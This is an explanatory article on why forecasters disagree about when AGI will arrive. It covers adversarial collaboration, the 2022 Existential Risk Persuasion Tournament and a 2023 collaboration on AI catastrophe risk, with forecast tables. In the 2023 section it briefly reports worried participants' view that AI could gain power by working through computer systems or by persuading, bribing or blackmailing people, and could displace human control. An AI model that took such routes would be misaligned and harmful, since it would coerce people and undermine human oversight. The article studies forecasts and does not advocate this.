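# Adversarial collaborations, debates and bets on when AGI will arrive

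## What the timeline dispute is about and how structured exchanges work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and estimates from people who study the question for a living differ by decades. Since 2021, forecasters who expect it within a few years and forecasters who expect it much later have taken part in tournaments, moderated dialogues and podcast debates, and have made public bets with each other. Some wanted to persuade the other side, while others mostly wanted to find out why they disagreed.

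People who know the subject well still disagree about when AGI will arrive, so the dispute is not simply a result of ignorance. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Oliver Habryka asked three specialists when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median answers were 4 years (Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI), 13 years (Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and 40 years (Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch). Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, and all three had access to much the same evidence.

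In theory this should not happen. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge among them. They also note that real people do not start from the same priors, which is the usual reason for not taking the theorem too literally. Someone who bases their prior on two centuries of steady economic growth and someone who bases theirs on ten years of AI research can read the same paper and both think it supports their view.

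Much of the dispute is about how to interpret facts that both sides can accept. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out the two interpretations in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (2025). People who expect AGI soon point to how quickly AI systems reach top scores on each new test and to the growing length of the tasks they can finish alone. They add that AI may take over AI research, which could quickly remove the remaining obstacles. People who expect AGI later reply that tests measure whatever is easy to score, while real jobs consist of overlapping tasks with unclear feedback. They also argue that automated researchers, however capable, might run short of computing power for experiments.

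### What a timeline contains

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. The median is the date by which that person thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. People usually quote the median, but it leaves out most of the forecast. For example, two people could both give a median of 13 years, with one putting nearly all the probability between years 10 and 16, and the other giving a 25% chance to the next four years and another 25% to dates more than 40 years off. Only the second person would see any urgency in the next four years.

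AGI timelines also tend to be lopsided, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that spending on computing hardware probably cannot keep growing at its recent rate much beyond 2030, so if AGI has not appeared by then, its chance of appearing in any given year starts to fall. That stretches the late end of the distribution and usually puts the single most likely year (the mode) before the median.

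Mixing up the mode and the median of a forecast has caused real confusion. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research extremely quickly. One of the co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, while 2027 remained the most likely single year. When the group, the AI Futures Project, later revised its forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Such a comparison can show a delay even if the forecast has not changed. The width of a forecast can also change on its own. In mid-2026 the group reported timelines only slightly shorter than before but felt somewhat more confident in them.

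The choice of milestone also matters. Habryka's question was about what AI could do, which employers might take years to act on. A question about economic growth above 5% a year is about effects, so it comes closer to what people call transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It still needs careful wording, because the world economy grew by about 6% in 2021 simply by recovering from the pandemic. The answer to a carelessly worded version would have been "yes" before ChatGPT existed. An operationalization is a wording of a vague question that is precise enough for a later observer to answer yes or no, and the observer's ruling is the resolution. Habryka warned that the questions in the dialogue were far from perfect operationalizations, and guessed that most people would give later dates for them than for "how long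 are your timelines?"

Whether forecasters appear to disagree can depend on the milestone they are asked about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest example, a 2023 project on the risk of AI catastrophe. A skeptical group gave a 90% probability, and a concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

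A single forecaster can also give different dates for different definitions of AGI. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander distinguishes AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap between them will be under one year, 50% under four years and 75% under ten. So two people's dates for "AGI" can be several years apart merely because each person means a different one of these milestones.

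### Adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaboration, the most demanding format for such disagreements, comes from psychology. Opponents agree in advance on a procedure and on what evidence should change each of their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term following an early attempt that went badly. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture, he recalls disagreeing about a visual effect some 40 years earlier with his wife, Anne Treisman, also a psychologist. Kahneman would design an experiment, and Treisman would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When that result came, she would find a reason within minutes why it was entirely compatible with her view. Kahneman did the same when Treisman designed a test of his theory.

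Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the result, defending a theory means inventing an extra complication to explain an outcome the person doesn't expect, so it is easier to concede provisionally. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to find that complication much more easily. They are not lying when they concede or when they later defend the theory.

Kahneman's later protocol tries to allow for this. It grew out of a dispute with Ralph Hertwig over the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. According to *Adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*, Kahneman blamed a mental shortcut, while Hertwig thought people were reading "and" in a sense the experimenters hadn't intended. Neither entirely trusted the other, so they chose an arbiter both trusted, Barbara Mellers. Under the protocol, both sides accept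 at the outset that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment. The arbiter keeps the records because the parties will later argue about what they had predicted. The three published in 2001. Kahneman had not known that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, took up the method and now runs the Adversarial Collaboration Project there with Cory Clark. Its rules require each side to state the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair. The two sides then design a test that both consider fair and agree in advance could change their minds. They publish the results together, regardless of who wins. A neutral moderator often enforces these rules.

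Most of the work goes into the wording. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether there is no difference, or whether extremists on both sides are more rigid. The adversaries listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. Only one, how far people update their beliefs when shown evidence, was acceptable to all of them. A moderator who had taken no part in the design then ran the analysis and found very small effects. Disputes about AGI timelines face the same problem with wording, because "AGI" is at least as hard to define as "rigidity".

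Tetlock also links this method to forecasting. The magazine Luckbox reports that a team of volunteers at Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project predicted world events more accurately than intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The best of these forecasters are called superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Several exchanges about AI have included them to balance the views of specialists, who may have entered the field because they already expected AGI soon. But the superforecasters' record covers short-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which the average question stayed open for 214 days, and they say nobody yet knows how much accuracy declines over many decades.

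A more basic difficulty in applying the method to AGI timelines is that the decisive observation lies in the future, whereas psychologists who disagree can run an experiment next month. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* advises that such projects work best on falsifiable, empirical questions, and less well when the parties do not agree on what counts as valid evidence. The date of AGI is an empirical question, but the parties disagree about whether a trend line is valid evidence for it.

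### Cruxes, debates, dialogues and bets

Forecasters therefore look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. A simple example is whether AI will get much better at transfer learning, which means using what was learned on one kind of task to become good quickly at a very different kind. An AI system trained on one genre of video game might, for instance, pick up another genre almost at once. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all said that a substantial improvement of that sort would shorten their timelines. A dramatic event is not necessarily a crux. In an example that accompanies the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the public code and data for the 2023 project, a participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and still says 3% when told to suppose that a cyberattack has killed or injured at least a hundred people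 before 2030.

These answers are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. Comparing two opponents' forecasts shows whether an observation would bring them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish convergent cruxes, whose resolution should on average shrink the disagreement, from divergent cruxes, whose resolution should on average widen it.

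The other formats omit some of these requirements. In a debate, each speaker argues for a position, usually before an audience, and nobody has to restate the opponent's view fairly or name evidence that would count against their own. Debates can still be informative, because a good opponent finds weak points that a friendly interviewer would miss. But they also encourage what Kahneman called "angry science", in which the critic caricatures the opposing view, refutes the weakest argument in that caricature and declares victory.

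A moderated dialogue is closer to adversarial collaboration. A neutral moderator keeps the parties on the same question and presses them for cruxes, but the parties do not normally commit to a test or a joint verdict. It also takes far less time. The November 2023 dialogue took three hours, whereas the median skeptic in the 2023 project spent 80 hours.

A bet is little more than a test. The parties need an operationalization, a date, odds and a judge, but they don't need to understand each other. With medians of 4 and 40 years, Kokotajlo and Erdil should each have been glad to bet at even odds on any date between late 2027 and 2063. But few people want to wait until 2045 to collect, so bettors tend to pick nearer and narrower milestones, and the bet may then settle something other than the dispute.

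### What would count as success

The obvious measure of success is whether the estimates are closer together afterwards than before. By this standard, one should not hope for much. Kahneman concluded from his career that people do not change their minds about anything that matters. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) report slightly more encouraging results in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Of the 29 scholars they questioned from 13 projects, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. None said that the results favoured the opponent. The sample included only people whose projects had been published or come close, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

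In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report that two camps disputing how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display moved closer in their confidence after seeing the results of joint experiments. People arguing about AGI mostly don't have such results to look at.

A more modest standard is that both sides understand their disagreement better, which was the most common outcome among the scholars Isch and colleagues questioned. This is easier to claim than to demonstrate, so a reasonable check is to ask each side to summarize the other's case and let the other side grade the summary.

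An exchange can also succeed by setting a later test, even if nobody changes their mind during it. The losing side may well explain the result away; Kahneman expected adversaries to go back on their commitments in good faith. Onlookers can still read what both sides wrote beforehand. Kahneman thought the method advances science this way, without changing the adversaries' minds, because it eventually becomes obvious to everyone except perhaps the theorist that a theory is in trouble.

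Convergence gets most of the attention because it can be reported as a number, but it isn't evidence of accuracy by itself. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in a 2022 tournament, specialists expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. If the two groups had talked until they agreed on 2032 or 2033, the specialists' forecast would have become less accurate. People can also converge out of politeness or deference. One contributor to the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, usually states probabilities with most of the deference to other people removed, so that estimates don't spread from one person to the next.

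News makes the measurement harder still. The 2023 project ran in April and May, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Six of the eleven concerned participants moved towards the skeptics by lowering their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but three of the six credited the response of policymakers and the public to recent AI developments. Timelines can also move quickly without an organized exchange. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading AI company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

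News can shrink the gap between forecasts without resolving the disagreement. If an announcement halved all three of the November 2023 medians, to 2, 6.5 and 20 years, the distance between the extremes would drop from 36 years to 18, but Erdil would still expect to wait ten times as long as Kokotajlo. To separate the effect of news from that of the exchange, organizers need a comparison group that reads the same news over the same weeks but takes no part in the exchange. Without one, they have to ask participants why they changed their forecasts, and participants may not know.

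## The 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) recorded participants' forecasts before they talked to each other and again after each round of discussion, which shows how far their forecasts moved. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related dangers. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Those two numbers may be swapped, because Hadshar also reports answers from 88 superforecasters to the questions on AI risk.

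AGI was one of many subjects in the tournament. The organizers mainly wanted probabilities for existential risks, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and they knew an ordinary forecasting tournament would not work. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good early indicators of the distant outcome are hard to find.

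### Four stages and two kinds of reward

In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament. Karger described four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field grouped together. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into teams containing both groups. In the last, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

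Everyone had to answer the questions on extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. For the shorter-run questions, the organizers set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030 using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they believe. One such rule penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and states *p* expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.7.

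Bonuses for accuracy on the long-run questions, some of which extend to 2100, would come too late to motivate participants, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and earned more the closer they came. Karger cited an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in which people scored this way on short-run questions did about as well as people scored against the truth, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But reciprocal scoring only helps if the group whose answers are being predicted is roughly right. The headline XPT figures are also mostly the participants' own stated beliefs, for which they earned no such reward.

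The tournament rewarded persuasion more directly. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. The aim was to pay people for improving others' forecasts as well as their own.

### When they expected AGI

The main question on AGI dates was when a single "advanced AI" system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A second question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organizers ran a survey with two broader definitions and no reward for accuracy.

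| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for "advanced AI" (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Later survey: by 2070, cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor, or has an equally profound effect | 13% | 25% | 20% |
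| Later survey: by 2070, world output in some year is more than 15% above any earlier year's | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

The AI experts' column needs care. Only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2070, but in the survey they gave AGI by that year a 13% chance. That difference is about as large as the one between superforecasters and experts on the Bostrom question for 2050. Some answers were incoherent. In the survey, the AI experts gave a 15% chance to a jump in world output of more than 15% by 2070, but a 5% chance to the same event by 2100. The medians of 2046 and 2060 show that the experts expected AI to advance sooner, but I would not treat either year as a considered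 view of when AGI will arrive.

The teams' arguments about timelines would still be familiar today. According to Hadshar, those arguing for short timelines cited impressive recent progress and hoped that scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI systems with more computing power and data) would continue to hold. Those arguing for longer timelines expected training data to run short, the last steps to be very hard, or new breakthroughs to be needed, and they pointed to the poor record of past AI predictions. Both sides cited war, since it might start an arms race or wreck the industry.

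Discussion brought the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI closer together, with the standard deviation falling by 38% during the tournament. The AI experts' standard deviation rose by 35%, but there were only nine experts, so one or two people could account for the increase.

### Catastrophe, extinction and how little the gap closed

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. According to Hadshar, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, they gave 3% and 0.38%.

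Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of this gap. In the later survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Without that assumption, the same people had given 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, but widened the gap from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

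Four months of argument had little effect either. In the private first stage, the AI experts had put the probability of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end, the experts had halved their estimate and the superforecasters had lowered theirs by about a quarter. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, compared with twelve times at the start. If the groups had been compromising, one would expect the superforecasters to have raised their estimate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' drop might reflect persuasion, or news that made people less concerned because AI safety was getting more attention.

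Dropout also makes the comparison less reliable. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the first and last medians came from different sets of people, some of the apparent change may reflect who stayed. Karger thought the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much, though that is hard to check.

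Morris, writing with the institute, recalls that the organizers had expected deliberation to lead forecasters to converge on similar probabilities. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, saw some people admit that they had overlooked a key fact. In other threads, discussion would stall after an expert cited the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster dismissed them as one philosopher's opinion.

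Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, especially where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. But this also fits a sincere belief that AI progress will start slowly and then accelerate.

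Reciprocal scoring gives only weak grounds for choosing between the groups. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks, and the top fifth of AI experts by this measure put extinction at 0.24%, below even the superforecasters' median, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

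The small probabilities may depend on how the question is presented. When the organizers surveyed several hundred members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%. They then showed the same people the odds of some familiar rare events, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents were picking the lowest number offered. As of the 2024 interview, the organizers had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how much their estimates would change.

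### Agreement about the next few years

The two camps mostly agreed in their forecasts for 2024 and 2030, so events by those dates could do little to show which camp was right. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of the inputs to AI progress with Epoch's default assumptions. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and experts expected $60 million. Superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year after that, and experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch assumed 34% to 91.4%. The two groups' growth forecasts were much closer to each other than to those of Epoch's specialists, who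 tracked the trend.

Economic growth looks like an exception. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. But only five of the AI experts who also took the later survey had answered that question in the tournament. When 23 AI experts answered it in the survey, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters. A good part of the gap Karger described may come from the small sample.

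Two people can agree about the next few years and still disagree about the century because, as Karger pointed out, a steady trend and an exponential one are hard to tell apart early on. People can also accept the same forecast of what AI will be able to do but differ over whether governments will restrain it or whether anyone will give it real power. As a result, many of the short-run questions did not work as early warnings. Morris explains that if worried and unworried people expect the same 2030, what happens by then will not show which of them is right about 2100. After 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

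### Objections from Alexander, McCluskey and other participants

Scott Alexander doubted that the tournament had tested the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues quote his argument that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Alexander also wondered whether some of the "AI experts" were people who made robot arms.

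Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, made a similar complaint. McCluskey did not notice anyone among the experts with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions. On this account, nobody had presented the best case for short timelines to the superforecasters, so they had not rejected it. But McCluskey saw only part of the tournament, and another participant made the opposite complaint, that the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their views.

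The format hindered discussion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement said that feedback in the written threads could take more than a week, and that teams consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent around 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Several wanted calls or smaller groups.

Recruitment may also have biased the results, though the direction is unclear. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. But Karger suggested that the most worried experts might have been too busy working on the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

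Karger replied that critics can make the complaint about effort of any such study, however many hours people put in, but the organizers took it seriously. Alexander published the objection in July 2023, after their follow-up project had finished, but they already knew that the tournament had been a poor place to pursue deep disagreements about AI. The follow-up therefore dealt only with AI and added moderators and video calls. To find stronger advocates for the worried side, the organizers asked staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism for recommendations. Alexander's objection became part of the first hypothesis that Rosenberg and colleagues examined. If the disagreement had survived only because people had not engaged properly or understood each other, weeks of concentrated argument about AI should have narrowed it.

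## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the tournament was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The date of AGI was relevant only as one source of the disagreement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven people who thought such a catastrophe very unlikely debated eleven who considered it a serious possibility. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they had begun. Their forecasts show how people can agree that AI will outperform humans this century and still expect very different futures.

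Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the project, defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, annual world output would stay below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

### How the eight weeks worked

The organizers recruited the skeptics from the tournament, looking for people who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked constructively with others. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people likely to give a figure above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at places such as Epoch. Several of the concerned participants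 also had strong forecasting records, so the two groups did not divide neatly into good forecasters and subject experts.

The organizers asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI and the future by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that the funder's staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no comparable reading or sessions to teach the concerned group about the skeptics' views.

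Participants first forecast the risk and explained their reasoning. Most of the debate then took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator present. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

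Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and selected four questions for about an hour's work each. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was, usually by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

The organizers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The extra reading and question sessions account for some of that difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

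### How far the estimates moved

These were the two groups' probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before and after the project:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly become more worried as a group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another skeptic's forecast rose only because the initial one contained a typo.

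None of the concerned participants raised their forecasts, and six lowered them. Going by the reasons that Rosenberg and colleagues collected in their Appendix 4, three of the six cited policy responses after GPT-4, and these three account for about three quarters of the group's fall. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public attitudes made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. The others went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Their forecasts fell by 38 points in total, compared with about 51 points for all eleven people in the group, whose mean fell by 4.6 points.

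News may not explain all of that. The participant who moved from 21% to 18% described thinking "a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which had not really been part of their original model. The skeptics had been arguing that society would respond to danger, so the discussion may have prompted this change as much as the news did.

Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, and one gave no reason. The last had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would not meet the project's definition. That lowered the forecast, but the participant may have been just as worried as before.

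### Powerful AI by 2100, but human control until 2450

Both groups estimated about a 90% chance that "powerful AI" would arrive by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The organizers proposed surveying a panel of US economists and counting powerful AI as having arrived if more than 60% of them agreed that it had.

Yet the concerned experts' median year for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The organizers defined displacement as AI dominating people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023.

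These answers are compatible because AI could be better than people at most cognitive work without controlling the world. Rosenberg and colleagues read the skeptics' written explanations and held three follow-up calls to find out what they thought would happen between those two stages. Some expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought physical skills would lag behind cognitive ones, which would make it hard for AI to gain power over physical resources. AI might also run short of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as humans do.

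Powerful AI might also exist without being widely used, because it costs too much or because people decide against it. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, against 4% for the median concerned participant. Other skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, or to act independently but under adequate control by humans or other AI systems. Some imagined humans and AI gradually merging.

The concerned group expected AI to go from powerful to dominant much faster than the skeptics did. They thought human-level AI would speed up AI research and would not need robots to affect the physical world, because it could work through computer systems or persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

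The skeptics' median of 2450 is better read as "not for centuries, if at all", because three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Rosenberg and colleagues take "never" to mean that they thought displacement less than 50% likely ever to happen. The question also covered futures that many people would welcome. When a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether it included humans deferring to AI advisers that really represented their interests, the organizers replied that it did and agreed that the question was highly imperfect.

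The apparent agreement about 2100 may hide a disagreement about timelines. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 can both give it a 90% chance by 2100. The groups were far apart on whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. These forecasts don't show whether the skeptics expected powerful AI to arrive late in the century or expected it sooner but with less effect on growth. The organizers later said that a question about capabilities closer to superintelligence was among those they most wished they had asked.

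### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the groups disagreed: poor engagement with each other's arguments, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

Alexander suspected that participants in the tournament had engaged poorly with the question, but the organizers found moderate evidence against poor engagement in the collaboration. Everyone spent at least about 25 hours on it, and Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved the members of the concerned group. In a final survey, participants gave the three best arguments for each side, and their versions of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents had written. Concerned participants listed the skeptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case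 for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Skeptics listed the concerned group's arguments that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human aims and that competition may make developers careless. One skeptic, whom the organizers call Blake, wrote in the voice of an annoyed opponent and complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The match was not complete. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The organizers also judged the match themselves, without directly asking participants whether the other side understood them, and some participants volunteered that it did not. Still, relations were mostly good. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic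 and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Isch and colleagues likewise found that personal conflicts in adversarial collaborations were generally minor.

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration hardly changed their views after studying AI safety, which suggests that they weren't skeptical simply because they knew too little. In a later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But that could be because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject.

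If different expectations for 2030 were the main cause of the disagreement, the groups' estimates of the risk should have moved much closer when both supposed that a particular event had happened by then. Mostly they did not. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The groups did disagree about the near future, but often about things that had little effect on their estimates of the risk. For example, the concerned group gave a median probability of 80% that by 2030 the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the skeptics gave 10%. Yet the median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk at all if this happened.

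Probability theory also limits how much the skeptics could expect their forecasts to move. A consistent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A single question is unlikely to look important to such a person. Several surprising events together might matter much more, but the organizers did not ask how forecasts would change in that case.

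**Longer-run expectations.** The evidence for this explanation was stronger. The organizers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. These were the median probabilities that at least one would occur in each period:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
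| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole thousand years, the skeptics' forecasts look somewhat like those of the concerned group, but with the trouble coming later. 80,000 Hours made this its idea of the week in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

Some of the agreement comes from combining very different outcomes. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that human misuse of AI would badly reduce well-being by 2100. But the skeptics' median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the concerned group's was 12%, or 600 times as high. Also, no one has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

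Timelines explain part of the difference. The skeptics thought that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction would need new breakthroughs and much better robotics, that developers would run late as they usually do, and that society would take time to adopt the results. Two participants in the concerned group said the difficulty of integrating AI into the economy was a good point. The concerned group replied that extending or combining existing methods might be enough, and that progress had already been faster than predicted.

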